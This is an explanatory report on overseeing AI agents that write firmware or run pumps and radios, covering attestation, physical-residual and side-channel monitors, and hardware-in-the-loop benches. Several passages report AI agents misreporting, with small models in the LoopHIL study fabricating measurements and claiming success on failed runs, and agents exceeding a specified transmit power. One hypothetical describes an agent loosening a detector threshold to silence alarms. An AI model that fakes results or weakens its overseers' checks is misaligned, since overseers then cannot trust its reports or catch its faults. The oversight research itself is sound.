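With the checks switched on, one benchmark suite took 1.1 percent longer on average and another 4.7 percent. The worst result was 28 percent, for a program that calls functions constantly. These figures cover only the processor's checks. The development board didn't yet support Trusted Firmware-M, the secure-side software that RunPBA extends, so Cirne and colleagues could run the complete system only in a simulator. The overhead is far below ENOLA's on its benchmarks, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different compiler settings.

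RunPBA detects corrupted addresses but not bad logic, so firmware that ignores a stop command can still pass both checks. After a violation, RunPBA can keep the firmware stopped until someone has assessed the fault. If the device controls a running pump, this is as dangerous as halting the firmware with a debugger.

### When measuring delays control

Traditional attestation switches off interrupts, the signals that let urgent tasks take over the processor, so that nothing can change the memory during the measurement. *ERASMUS* reports that one measurement takes 7 seconds on an 8-megahertz device with 10 kilobytes of memory. In that time the water in the tank rises 35 millimetres, more than the 30-millimetre margin its simple backup controller needs.

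A method called SMARM measures the memory one block at a time and lets urgent tasks run between blocks. It measures the blocks in a secret random order, which makes it harder for malicious code to avoid measurement by moving from block to block. In the worst case, one pass still misses such code about 37 percent of the time. Seven passes reduce this to less than 0.1 percent (0.37⁷ ≈ 0.00095) but take seven times as long.

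In *SMARM+*, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) measured how block size affected a control task, using a 110-megahertz board and two common real-time operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr. With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the task kept its normal rate. With 4,096-byte blocks, it ran at 27 percent of that rate on FreeRTOS and 32 percent on Zephyr. A complete measurement took about half a second in either case.

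Even a task that runs only ten times a second slowed down this much, although each large block kept interrupts off for less than 4 milliseconds. This is probably because the operating system's clock fell behind. The system keeps time by counting regular interrupts, or ticks, and needs at least 1,000 a second to run the fastest task in the experiment. At that rate, counting only one tick every 3.8 milliseconds would make the clock run at about 26 percent of the correct speed, which is very close to the FreeRTOS result. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) describes this kind of drift and proposes a way to correct the clock and release overdue tasks afterwards. Without a correction, a pump controller could also record the wrong times in its logs.

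Small blocks avoid the problem but use more secure memory, because the device has to store their order. For 512 blocks of 1,024 bytes, the list takes 512 × 9 bits, or 576 bytes. With 64-byte blocks, it takes 13 kilobytes. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon can shrink the longer list to 1 kilobyte, but the measurement then takes 9.3 seconds instead of 0.6. For this board, 1,024-byte blocks look like the sensible choice.

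Sending path evidence can also delay control. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), current designs that guarantee delivery of the evidence don't let the application resume until the verifier confirms receipt. If the network failed before the confirmation arrived, the pump controller would stay paused while the tank filled.

### Proving that a function produced a reading

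An overseer may care less about the whole program than about one number, such as the water level. A proof of execution shows that a particular function ran and produced a particular output. Earlier designs abandoned the proof if anything interrupted the function, so other tasks had to wait. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, allow interruptions but protect the function's memory while other code runs. The device signs the following items together:

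signature = Sign(key, hash of function, challenge, interference log, timing log, output)

The interference log lists attempts by other code to access the function's memory or peripherals. The timing log lists every interruption and how long it lasted, and the verifier decides which delays are acceptable. For example, if the function paused for 3 seconds between reading the gauge and reporting the level, the water could have risen 15 millimetres.

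In tests of eight programs, each running as the only task, the protection increased running time by 10.6 to 19.8 percent, and the increase grew with the number of tasks. Handling an interrupt took up to about 120 extra clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond, which even a 1-millisecond control loop could tolerate. The reports were 84 to 244 bytes long, small enough for a device to send over a slow radio link.

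The main benefit for an overseer is that neither the agent nor other software on the device can alter the reading unnoticed once the function has produced it. The proof covers the reading only from the point when the chip converts the gauge's signal into a number. If the gauge's float has stuck at 0.3 metres, the approved function will read 0.3, the device will sign it, and the verifier will accept it, even if the tank is overflowing.

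### Approved code and sensible commands

The verifier can only compare a device with the reference it is given. If a build system automatically adds each of the agent's builds to the approved list, attestation will confirm that the agent's latest code is running, even if that code contains mistakes. The table of allowed paths, as in the monitor that Sachenbacher and colleagues propose, comes from the same program and so includes its faulty paths. Someone other than the agent has to decide which builds go on the list, based on evidence of how the firmware behaves.

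Corrupted data can also make correct code do the wrong thing. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change data without changing the program's execution path, and Armanuzzaman and colleagues exclude data-only attacks. If a fault changes the stored height of the tank from 2 metres to 3, the approved firmware may follow an allowed path and still overfill it.

Like a processor trace, path evidence leaves out the agent's reasons. A count of 75 passes confirms that the syringe pump carried out a command for 0.011 millilitres, but not that the agent was right to ask for that amount.

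## Checking physical effects with independent sensors

A pump that sends no telemetry still moves water, draws current and emits a weak electromagnetic signal. An overseer can measure these effects from outside, without a device log, an open debug port or a key stored in the chip. Some methods compare the physical process with a model of how it should behave. Others infer what a processor is doing from its power use or electromagnetic emissions.

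### Adding up small differences

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted. In the model of the tank, nothing drains out, and the water rises 5 millimetres a second at full speed and proportionately less at lower speeds. Each second, the monitor looks up the last speed command in the gateway's log, predicts the change in level and subtracts it from the change the gauge measured. If the relay sticks after a stop command, the monitor predicts no change but the water keeps rising 5 millimetres a second, so the residual is 5 millimetres each second.

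The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. That works badly here because the gauge can be wrong by 10 millimetres in either direction, so the measured change between two readings can be wrong by 20. A limit high enough to prevent false alarms would usually miss a pump stuck at full speed.

*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a common alternative, the cumulative-sum detector or CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

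S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − b)

S(k) is the total after reading k, r(k) is the latest residual, and b is an allowance that the detector subtracts at each reading. The total starts at 0 and can't fall below it, so a long quiet period can't produce a negative total that would hide a later fault. When S exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to 0. The 2019 paper uses the absolute value of each difference, but in the tank example the residual keeps its sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

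Suppose a faulty motor driver keeps the pump running at 40 percent after a stop command. The residual is then a steady 2 millimetres each second. With an allowance of 1 millimetre and a threshold of 20, the total grows by 2 − 1 = 1 millimetre a second. It reaches the threshold after 20 seconds and exceeds it at the 21st, triggering the alarm. By then, the water has risen 42 of its 500 spare millimetres. If the pump is stuck at full speed, the total grows by 4 millimetres a second and the alarm comes at the 6th second.

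These times assume a perfect gauge. The real gauge's errors don't accumulate, because a reading that is too high makes one change look too large and the next too small. Over any period they add at most 20 millimetres to the total, so they can't trigger the alarm by themselves. But they can delay it, at worst until the 41st second at 40 percent speed and the 11th second at full speed.

The allowance absorbs small faults as well as small errors in the model. If a leaking valve raised the water by 0.9 millimetres a second, the total would stay near 0 and the tank would overflow after about nine minutes. If the pump delivered 25 percent more water than the model assumes, though, normal filling at full speed would leave a residual of 1.25 millimetres a second and cause a false alarm after 81 seconds.

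Engineers can choose the allowance and threshold by studying past residuals, as *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) does. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, instead derive the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate. They also calculate how far false sensor readings could push a process off course without triggering an alarm. This is often the more useful result for a plant owner, who needs to know whether an undetected deviation could do damage.

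A small residual doesn't mean the agent made a good decision. If the agent mistakenly orders full speed when the tank is nearly full, the model predicts a rise of 5 millimetres a second, the gauge shows the same rise, and the residual stays at 0 until the tank overflows. The overseer still needs a fixed limit like the one the simple backup controller enforces.

### Results from a water-treatment testbed

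Most factories have more complicated physics than a tank, so researchers often train software on recorded data to recognise normal behaviour. Many test their detectors on SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), SWaT treats about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. *SRLR* (2025) describes SWaT's best-known recording, which covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12 percent of the readings from those four days were taken during an attack. The number of attacks is given as 36 in some papers and 41 in others.

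*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports some of the best SWaT results. Its small neural network detected 13,387 of 13,495 short anomalous sequences of readings, a miss rate of 0.8 percent, and raised false alarms on 342 of 16,496 normal ones, a rate of 2.1 percent. But 45 percent of the sequences in this test were anomalous, far more than in the original recording, let alone in an ordinary plant. If 100 sequences in 100,000 were anomalous, the same rates would give 99 correct alarms and about 2,070 false ones.

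Even a low false-alarm rate may not last. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converted the residuals of five published detectors into comparable anomaly scores and set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the normal moments in the training data. At these thresholds, four of the detectors flagged 78 to 80 percent of the normal moments in SWaT's later test recording. The fifth, GeCo, which builds explicit models of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3 percent.

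Shi and colleagues can't say what had changed in the plant. The scores from some of the four detectors still contained useful evidence, but badly placed thresholds wasted it. One measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GeCo reached 0.887 on SWaT, and two of the failing detectors were above 0.83. A third was at 0.428, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful.

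Continually updating a detector's definition of normal can keep it current, but it can also make detection worse. Shi and colleagues tested this on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, from SWaT and two other testbeds, using a moving window of the previous 12 hours. A screening test had suggested that the old definition was out of date in seven combinations, and updating improved four of these. It worsened all eight combinations that the test had not flagged. GeCo's AUC on SWaT fell by 0.369, to little better than guessing. Data from a long attack can enter the window, and the detector then treats the attack as normal. A slow fault caused by an agent could have the same effect, so a person should approve each update.

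Published scores also depend on how researchers count detections. Some use "point adjustment", which credits a detector with an entire attack if it flags any moment of it. If a detector flagged one second of a 1,000-second attack, this adjustment would raise its detection rate for that attack from 0.1 to 100 percent. Shi and colleagues don't use it and cite earlier research showing that it can inflate results. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for power grids, recommends three plainer measures: the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms, and the time to the first correct alarm. The time to the first correct alarm matters most for the tank, because an alarm after 101 seconds is too late.

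The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) ran several kinds of CUSUM on SWaT data. One averaged 536, 1,135 or 2,308 readings before a false alarm, depending on its setting. At one reading a second, even the longest would mean a false alarm about every 38 minutes, more often than most operators could usefully check. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays every real alarm. Doubling the tank's threshold to 40 millimetres would move the alarm in the first example from the 21st second to the 41st.

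### An AI agent that writes the model

A good physical model used to require an engineer to work out equations for each plant. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) gave this job to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent received a description of a water network and a year of normal data. It proposed relations that should always hold, for example that a pump has no flow when it is off, or that the change in a tank's level equals inflow minus outflow. Software tested each proposal on normal data, and the agent revised the relations until false alarms were rare. The finished detector contains about twenty equations and runs without the AI model.

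On BATADAL, a public benchmark of attacks on a water distribution network, the agent's detectors flagged 87 percent of the hours under attack, while the best of six statistical and neural-network detectors flagged 35 percent. About 89 percent of the hours flagged by the agent's detectors were real attacks, compared with about 90 percent for the best of the six. The agent's equations did better because many attacks produced readings that looked plausible individually. For example, a copied water level can look normal but be inconsistent with the pressure at the next pumping station.

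Testing the equations on data mattered more than having a description of the plant. The combined score for accuracy and coverage fell from 0.88 to about 0.60 when agents had the full description but no data. It was still 0.86 when they had data with anonymous labels and almost no description.

This approach is attractive for overseeing agents because a person can read twenty equations before putting them into service, which isn't possible in the same way with a neural network. The agent that produces the equations should still be different from the one that runs the plant, since otherwise both may make the same mistakes. The test also covered much slower events than the tank overflow. BATADAL contains one reading an hour and its attacks last from 24 to 110 hours, while the tank overflows in 100 seconds. All the detectors largely missed one attack, which altered the tank level sent to a controller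 while the reported level stayed in its normal range. The agent's detectors flagged only 19 percent of that attack.

A residual may grow because the pump is stuck, a pipe has burst, the gauge is faulty, or the agent's firmware ignored a command. *HydroJEV* (2026) tried to sort such events automatically in simulated water networks. Across six test sets, it recognised 24 to 82 percent of physical faults, 50 to 66 percent of sensor faults and only 16 to 50 percent of cyberattacks. An investigator will still need the command log, and perhaps a processor trace, to tell whether the agent was to blame.

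### Measuring power use at the outlet

A current sensor on the pump motor's cable is the quickest check for a stuck relay. If the controller reports a speed of 0 but the motor is drawing its usual current, the pump hasn't stopped. The sensor needs no model of the tank and can respond within a second or so, but it would not detect when the motor turns without moving any water.

Power use also reveals something about the software inside a device. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) used it to look for common malware on machines whose makers wouldn't let owners install antivirus software. They tested a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a computer from an electrical substation. They put a small resistor in the power outlet and measured the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. A program then classified each five-second stretch as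 normal or abnormal.

With malware it had seen in training, the system was right 94 percent of the time on the compounder and 99.5 percent on the substation computer. With new malware, its accuracy fell to 88.5 and 84.9 percent. These figures are less impressive than they look because 79 percent of the compounder's samples and 86 percent of the substation computer's were infected. A program that always answered "infected" would have scored those percentages on the full datasets.

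The compounder's pump was easy to detect because the machine's total power use rose by more than 30 percent when the pump switched on. An overseer may therefore be able to tell what a machine is physically doing by measuring its power use at the outlet, even if the software's activity is hard to interpret.

### How emissions reveal a program's rhythm

A processor draws a burst of current at each clock tick. The size of the burst depends on which circuits the instruction uses, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic signal that a nearby coil can pick up. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* how repetition in a program appears in this signal. If the clock runs at frequency f and each pass through a loop takes time T, the signal's spectrum has peaks at f ± 1/T, f ± 2/T and so on.

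Suppose the pump controller runs at 100 megahertz and spends most of its time in a loop of 1,000 clock cycles. The loop repeats 100,000 times a second, so the signal's peaks nearest the clock frequency are at 99.9 and 100.1 megahertz. If the firmware hangs in a shorter loop of 200 cycles, the peaks move to 99.5 and 100.5 megahertz. A monitor can detect this shift without information about what either loop does. Irregular programs are harder to recognise because their signal spreads into a broad hump.

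Researchers have applied the idea to industrial controllers for more than a decade. *Detecting Malicious Software Execution in Programmable Logic Controllers Using Power Fingerprinting* demonstrated it on a Siemens S7 without loading any software onto the controller. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) used electromagnetic signals from another Siemens model. *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (Zonouz, 2017) described a monitor for an Allen Bradley controller that captures each new control program on its way to the device, runs through the program's possible paths and learns the emissions each path produces.

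Modern processors with several cores are harder to monitor because the cores' signals overlap. Bae and colleagues separated the signals on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer with four cores, by placing a very fine probe over the best spot for each core. They ran four ordinary tasks at the same time while starting an unfamiliar program on each core in turn. The monitor's AUC was above 0.995 on every core when it averaged the signal over 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most industrial processes.

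This result came from a laboratory test with one kind of unfamiliar program, a fixed clock speed and an open case. Mapping the chip to find the right spots took about 10 hours, though each type of chip needs this only once. The method doesn't yet support processors that change their clock speed to save energy, as many do. Bae and colleagues suggest building measurement ports into the case, which would help only with new equipment.

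### Code that has to run to be noticed

Small microcontrollers, which are closer to what a pump would contain, give cleaner signals. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of an Atmel XMEGA chip as it encrypted short messages. They trained a detector only on recordings from the original firmware, then loaded altered versions onto the chip. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal recordings, the detector caught 93.2 percent of recordings from firmware with all the alterations combined. Results for single alterations varied greatly.

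| Alteration to the firmware | Recordings detected |
|---|---|
| Extra computation for certain inputs | 100% |
| A delay after the encryption | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in the result | 52.6% |
| An extra command that the test never used | 0% |

A device does hardly any extra work to produce a wrong bit, but in a pump controller that bit could turn a stop command into something else. The extra command went unnoticed because code draws no power when it isn't running. If an agent has written new firmware for the pump, measuring an hour of routine filling therefore doesn't test the emergency stop. Someone has to trigger the stop while the instruments are recording, which is easier on a test bench before the pump is in service.

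All the recordings came from a single chip in a single session. Shukry, Kargl and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for IoT Microcontrollers Using Power Side-Channel Fingerprinting*, show why that matters. They measured seven ESP32 boards and seven Arduino boards in four sessions over 45 days to find out whether somebody had swapped a board for another of the same model running the same firmware. Tiny manufacturing differences give each board its own power signature.

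A neural network recognised the right board 93.9 percent of the time and wrongly accepted another one 9.9 percent of the time. With simple statistics such as averages, the rates on the same recordings were 66.4 percent and 35.8 percent. When the researchers left a board out of training, the network wrongly accepted it 26 percent of the time. This last result is the most relevant to a real swap, where the replacement would be new to the monitor, and the error rate is too high to rely on the network alone. Because boards differ, a detector trained on one pump controller may also need adjusting for the next.

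### Relearning the signal after an update

Any firmware update can change the signal that the monitor has learned as normal. Thummala and colleagues say that a different compiler, clock setting or supply voltage can also change it, and that slow drift in the measuring equipment may require recalibration.

In *From Capture–Recapture to No Recapture*, Vedros, Vakanski and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid new measurements by predicting the signal from the updated program. They trained a neural network to generate signals for new code, using emissions from an ATmega2560, a simple microcontroller, and the instructions and stored values that produced them. Detectors trained on these artificial signals had an AUC within about 1 percentage point of those trained on real ones. The chip runs one task at a time and has no cache, which makes its signal unusually predictable, so it isn't clear that the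 method would work on a larger processor.

As with attestation, a reference made from the agent's firmware includes any mistakes the agent made. A model of the tank avoids this problem. Water rises at the same rate whichever firmware version runs the pump, so the residual and its threshold don't need to change after an update. For agents that write firmware, this is a strong reason to start with the physical process and add power or electromagnetic monitoring only where the process gives too little information.

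Physical models also go out of date as equipment wears. A worn pump might deliver 25 percent less water than a new one. A second CUSUM with the same settings, used to detect missing water, would then raise a false alarm after 81 seconds of filling at full speed. An engineer can remeasure the pump's flow and correct the model, but should first check that the cause is wear and not, say, a leaking pipe.

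### What makes a sensor independent

The process readings in the SWaT recording come from the plant's controllers and supervisory system. Those readings are fine for research on detectors, but an overseer can't assume that the controllers pass on correct numbers. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a SWaT attack that manipulated a tank's level sensor readings to make the tank overflow.

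If a second level gauge is wired to bypass the pump controller, the controller can't alter the gauge's readings. The gauge should also have its own power supply, or a blown fuse could stop both the controller's reports and the gauge's readings. Those readings should go to a separate recorder, over a network that neither the gateway nor the agent controls. The recorder also needs a reliable clock so that an investigator can match the readings with the commands in the gateway's log.

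The agent may read the gauge, but it must not be able to write to anything that affects the reading or the alarm, including the stored data, calibration, model, allowance and threshold. If a maintenance agent raised the allowance from 1 to 6 millimetres to get rid of nuisance alarms, the detector would no longer respond to a pump stuck at full speed, even though all the readings would still be correct. Many modern gauges have their own firmware, so the agent's permission to update devices must not extend to them.

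Outlet and electromagnetic sensors meet several of these conditions almost automatically. Clark and colleagues kept their equipment outside the monitored machine, so the machine could not change the measurement. Shukry and colleagues compare external current measurement with an earlier method in which a board measures its own hardware and reports the result. Unlike that method, external measurement does not depend on the board's firmware being sound. The sensors lose this independence if the agent administers the computer that stores and analyses the recordings.

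Sensors on separate cables can still fail from the same physical cause. Two identical floats in the same dirty water can both stick, so a float and a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank make a better pair. If they disagree, the overseer can't immediately tell which is right, but knows that one of them needs attention. Comparing the two would reveal the stuck float from the previous section, whose false reading the device signed, within seconds of the pump starting.

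Some damage would not make the two sensors disagree. If the agent filled the tank from the wrong source, neither the sensors nor the simple backup controller would detect it. A water-quality probe might, but only for the substances it measures, and only if somebody thought of the danger before buying the equipment. The agent might also run the pump at night, when electricity is cheap, and keep the neighbours awake. Every reading would stay within its limits, and few pump owners would think to install a microphone to detect the noise.

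## Testing agents on real hardware before deployment

Sensors around a working pump detect a mistake only after it happens, perhaps with 100 seconds left before the tank overflows. A test bench lets engineers look for mistakes before deployment, with no water at risk. They can test firmware that an agent has written, or let the agent operate the equipment and watch what it does.

### A real controller and a simulated tank

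Engineers in the car and power industries used hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing long before AI agents could write firmware. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes a setup in which a physical controller exchanges signals with a computer that simulates the process. Software-in-the-loop testing simulates the controller as well, which is cheaper but can't show how the actual chip behaves.

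To test the pump controller with HIL, an engineer puts it on a bench and connects its pump and gauge wires to a simulator. Suppose the gauge produces 5 volts per metre of water, so the normal level of 1.5 metres gives 7.5 volts. Every 10 milliseconds, the simulator reads the speed signal from the controller and calculates the new level in metres:

level(k+1) = level(k) + 0.005 × speed × 0.01

The speed ranges from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). At full speed, the simulated water rises 0.05 millimetres per step, so the simulator raises the voltage on the gauge wire by 0.25 millivolts each step. The controller reads this voltage as it would read a real gauge, runs its firmware and sets its output, which the simulator reads at the next step. The test uses the same chip and firmware that will go into service, so it can reveal a timing fault or a wrongly configured pin on the bench.

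The simulation must run at the same speed as the real process. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) calls this real-time simulation, in which a step that represents 10 milliseconds must take 10 milliseconds. If the computer took 12 milliseconds per step, the simulated tank would overflow after 120 seconds instead of 100, and a controller too slow for the real tank could pass the test. Test equipment must therefore be faster than the fastest part of the process, according to *A Framework for Real Time Hardware in the loop Simulation* (2014). The water level in a tank changes slowly, but car makers typically need a cycle of 1 millisecond, as *Development and Testing of Automotive Ethernet-Networks together in one Tool* (2014) reports.

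### Faults without a flood

On the bench, engineers can create dangerous faults on purpose. They imitate a stuck relay by programming the simulator to ignore the stop signal and let the water keep rising. They imitate a stuck float by holding the gauge wire at 1.5 volts, the signal for 0.3 metres, whatever the simulated level. They can make the relay fault happen at every stop, without causing a real flood, even if the relay would normally stick only once in a thousand stops.

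The controller needs no modification because the faults enter through its wires. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026), which concerns cars, the engineer chooses the type of fault, the signal it affects and when it occurs. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) compares the result with a "golden run", a recording of the same test without faults. In the tank's golden run, the controller switches off the pump at 1.5 metres. With a stuck float, it keeps pumping and the simulated tank overflows, unless the firmware has a rule to prevent this, such as stopping the pump if the level reading hasn't risen after ten seconds.

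Faults can also occur inside the computer. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests automated driving, delays the sensor data and shifts the assumed position of the sensors. It also flips single bits in the processors' registers to show how the errors spread through the driving software.

In the most common setup, the bench exchanges only low-voltage signals with the controller, between about -10 and +10 volts, and simulates the relay and motor. Such a test shows how the firmware responds to a stuck relay, but not whether the relay in the real pump will stick.

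Classic HIL testing suits both main kinds of agent. If an agent writes firmware, engineers can run each new build against the simulated tank before it reaches a pump. If an agent sends commands, they can connect it to the bench controller through its usual gateway and let it fill the simulated tank. Either way, they can read the exact water level from the simulator, and they don't need to give the agent permission to change the simulator.

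### Two meanings of "in the loop"

Recent AI papers use the term "hardware-in-the-loop" (HIL) more loosely. *AutoEmbed* (2026) applies it to a platform on which language models develop software for connected devices. In such papers, the loop usually runs between the agent and a circuit board, and there may be no simulated process. The agent writes firmware, flashes it to the board, observes what happens and makes corrections. The Agentic HIL package also uses the term in this sense.

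Running firmware on a board that sits untouched on a desk tests it in only one situation. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that programmed a light sensor to alternate between ultraviolet and visible light but set a wrong bit. The sensor never entered ultraviolet mode, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is also the correct reading indoors, so the serial output looked fine. The mistake became visible only when the agent could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and saw that the reading stayed at zero.

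### What agents reported and what instruments measured

*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real radio equipment and checked the agents' reports against the hardware. Radio is a demanding test because a link works only if several devices use the same frequency, timing and packet format. If a transmitter's timer is off by half a percent, its firmware still compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects the packets.

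The bench had two software-defined radios, whose behaviour a program can change. One transmitted and the other received. For two of the four tasks, the researchers added a tag, a small microcontroller that communicates by backscatter. It sends data by switching its antenna to change how it reflects another device's signal. The hardest task also required a commercial receiver, the CC1310 from Texas Instruments, to accept the tag's packets.

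Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each task once in each of two set-ups, for a total of 24 runs per set-up. In the ordinary set-up, the model ran in its maker's coding agent with the hardware attached. In the other, it could reach the bench only through LoopHIL, a set of tools with built-in limits, expert notes and automatic checks.

| Task | Completed, ordinary set-up | Completed, LoopHIL | Unsupported claims, ordinary set-up | Unsupported claims, LoopHIL |
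|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit a steady signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Send packets by radio and decode 100 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Decode 100 packets from a backscatter tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Get the commercial receiver to accept 500 packets from a tag | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 7 | 4 |

With one run per combination, luck could easily explain a difference of one on any task. The jump from one to five on the hardest task is more convincing. Shah and colleagues attribute it to LoopHIL's receiver tools, which saved agents from configuring the commercial receiver from scratch. They tested LoopHIL only as a whole, so the results don't separate the effects of the tools, the notes and the checks.

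The agent first specifies the frequency, power, bit rate and packet format it intends to use. LoopHIL compares these with the task's minimum requirements and locks them, so the agent can't make the test easier later. A "verification ladder" then takes its own measurements and works through a fixed series of checks, stopping at the first failure and reporting the device and layer at fault. The order keeps faults from being attributed to the wrong source. The ladder measures the tag's signal relative to the carrier, the steady signal the tag reflects, so an error in the carrier isn't attributed to the tag.

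A separate check graded every run in both set-ups. It decoded the agent's recording with its own software, confirmed that the radio had made it and, for the hardest task, compared the agent's log with the receiver's output. Shah and colleagues counted an unsupported claim when an agent reported figures that met every threshold but the hardware evidence didn't support them.

All eleven unsupported claims came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the ordinary set-up, they wrote the expected answer into the results, reported values that no measurement could have produced, or generated a "measurement" in software. Anyone who relied on the reported numbers would have counted all these runs as successes.

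LoopHIL reduced the number of false claims of success mainly by reducing the number of failures. In the ordinary set-up, the two small models failed seven of their eight runs and claimed success in all seven. With LoopHIL, they failed five runs and still claimed success in four of them.

The four larger models made no unsupported claims, but they had few opportunities to do so because they failed only four of their 16 ordinary runs and none of their 16 LoopHIL runs. Four failures without a false report are encouraging, but far too few to justify dropping the independent check.

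The radios' output power gives the clearest evidence for enforced limits. In the first task, the prompt specified 0 dBm, which is 1 milliwatt. In the ordinary set-up, agents transmitted at up to about 19 decibels more, or roughly 80 times the power. The prompt did not keep the power down, whether the agents miscalculated or never checked. With LoopHIL, every run transmitted at the specified power because the software enforced it before any command reached the radio, much as a gateway would. However, LoopHIL calculates some limits from the settings that the agent's firmware declares, so a wrong declaration could get past them, and an instrument still has to measure the signal.

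### Better instruments, and a stricter receiver

Shah and colleagues repeated the third task with a logic analyser, an instrument that records when a pin switches between 0 and 1. All six models used it through LoopHIL, and completions rose from four to five. In the ordinary set-up, only two models captured anything with it, and completions fell from three to two. Differences of one run are weak evidence about success, but the difference in use is clear. Capturing data also didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, as one agent saw that the tag's processor wasn't running but wrongly blamed the wiring.

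In a version of the hardest task, the researchers added an energy meter and told agents to reduce the tag's power use once the link worked. With LoopHIL, one of six models completed this version, compared with five without the energy goal. In the ordinary set-up, two did. The extra steps used up time, and each power-saving change could shift the tag's timing.

LoopHIL's ladder decodes packets with a software-defined radio, which tolerates much larger timing errors than the CC1310, the commercial receiver. A change could therefore pass every check on the ladder and still leave the CC1310 unable to decode anything. In one run, the commercial receiver stopped producing output after the agent changed how the tag assembled its packets, and the agent undid the change. Shah and colleagues had anticipated this gap, which is why they graded completion separately. A bench test of the pump would have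 the same weakness if the simulated motor tolerated signals that the real one didn't.

In six runs, the agent measured the tag's power consumption, and in five of these it reduced consumption by 19 to 96 percent while the tag still sent valid packets. In three runs, the agent reported power figures without measuring them, and in another it reported a reduction when consumption had risen.

### What feedback does for the agent

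Other studies support the idea that agents do better work when they can observe the hardware. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on adapting AI software to three small chips. An agent might have to shrink an object detector to fit a chip's memory, or make a camera use less current. It had up to ten attempts and received one of three levels of feedback after each. With "score only", the agent learned whether the attempt had worked and how well. "Documents" added manuals for the chip, and "hardware feedback" added measurements and logs from the device.

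| Task | Score only | Documents | Hardware feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit an object detector onto a chip | 0% | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| Fit a speech transcriber onto a chip | 16.7% | 19.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep peak current below a limit | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Reduce energy per detection | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Keep a chip cool at room temperature | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Keep a chip cool on a warm surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

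The percentages are the share of attempts that produced a working result, averaged across the models. Hardware feedback had the highest average on every task. The paper's headline claim that leading models fail entirely without hardware feedback is too broad. It holds for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the object detector, but GPT-5.4 succeeded on that task in 40 percent of attempts with documents alone and a high reasoning budget. On the peak-current task, Claude Opus 4.7 did better with documents (90 percent) than with hardware feedback (70 percent).

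In one of the best results, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a detector that scored 18.0 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.2 percent for a human expert's version on the same chip.

Written advice can also make a large difference, if it comes from people who know the hardware. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces IoT-SkillsBench, which has 42 tasks for each of three boards, ranging from switching a light to coordinating several sensors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the firmware in a single pass, with no feedback from the board. The model did this without notes, with notes from another language model, and with notes from human experts, which makes 378 combinations of task, board and note condition.

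Without notes, 87 of 126 programs worked on the first attempt. With notes from a language model, 84 did, and with expert notes, 120 did. Expert notes would probably help less with new tasks, because the experts had seen the model's failed code for these tasks before writing the notes.

The programs written without notes also show why compiling is a poor test. Of these 126 programs, 115 compiled and loaded onto the board, but 28 of those then misbehaved. Zhao and colleagues, from an overlapping group at Duke University, found a similar proportion with newer models and far more runs. Their system, EmbedGym, runs the firmware on simulated chips connected to simulated sensors, circuits and networks. Eight models attempted 598 tasks at three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 runs. When agents had only compiler feedback, 99.7 percent of their programs compiled, but 19.9 percent of those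 failed when EmbedGym ran them.

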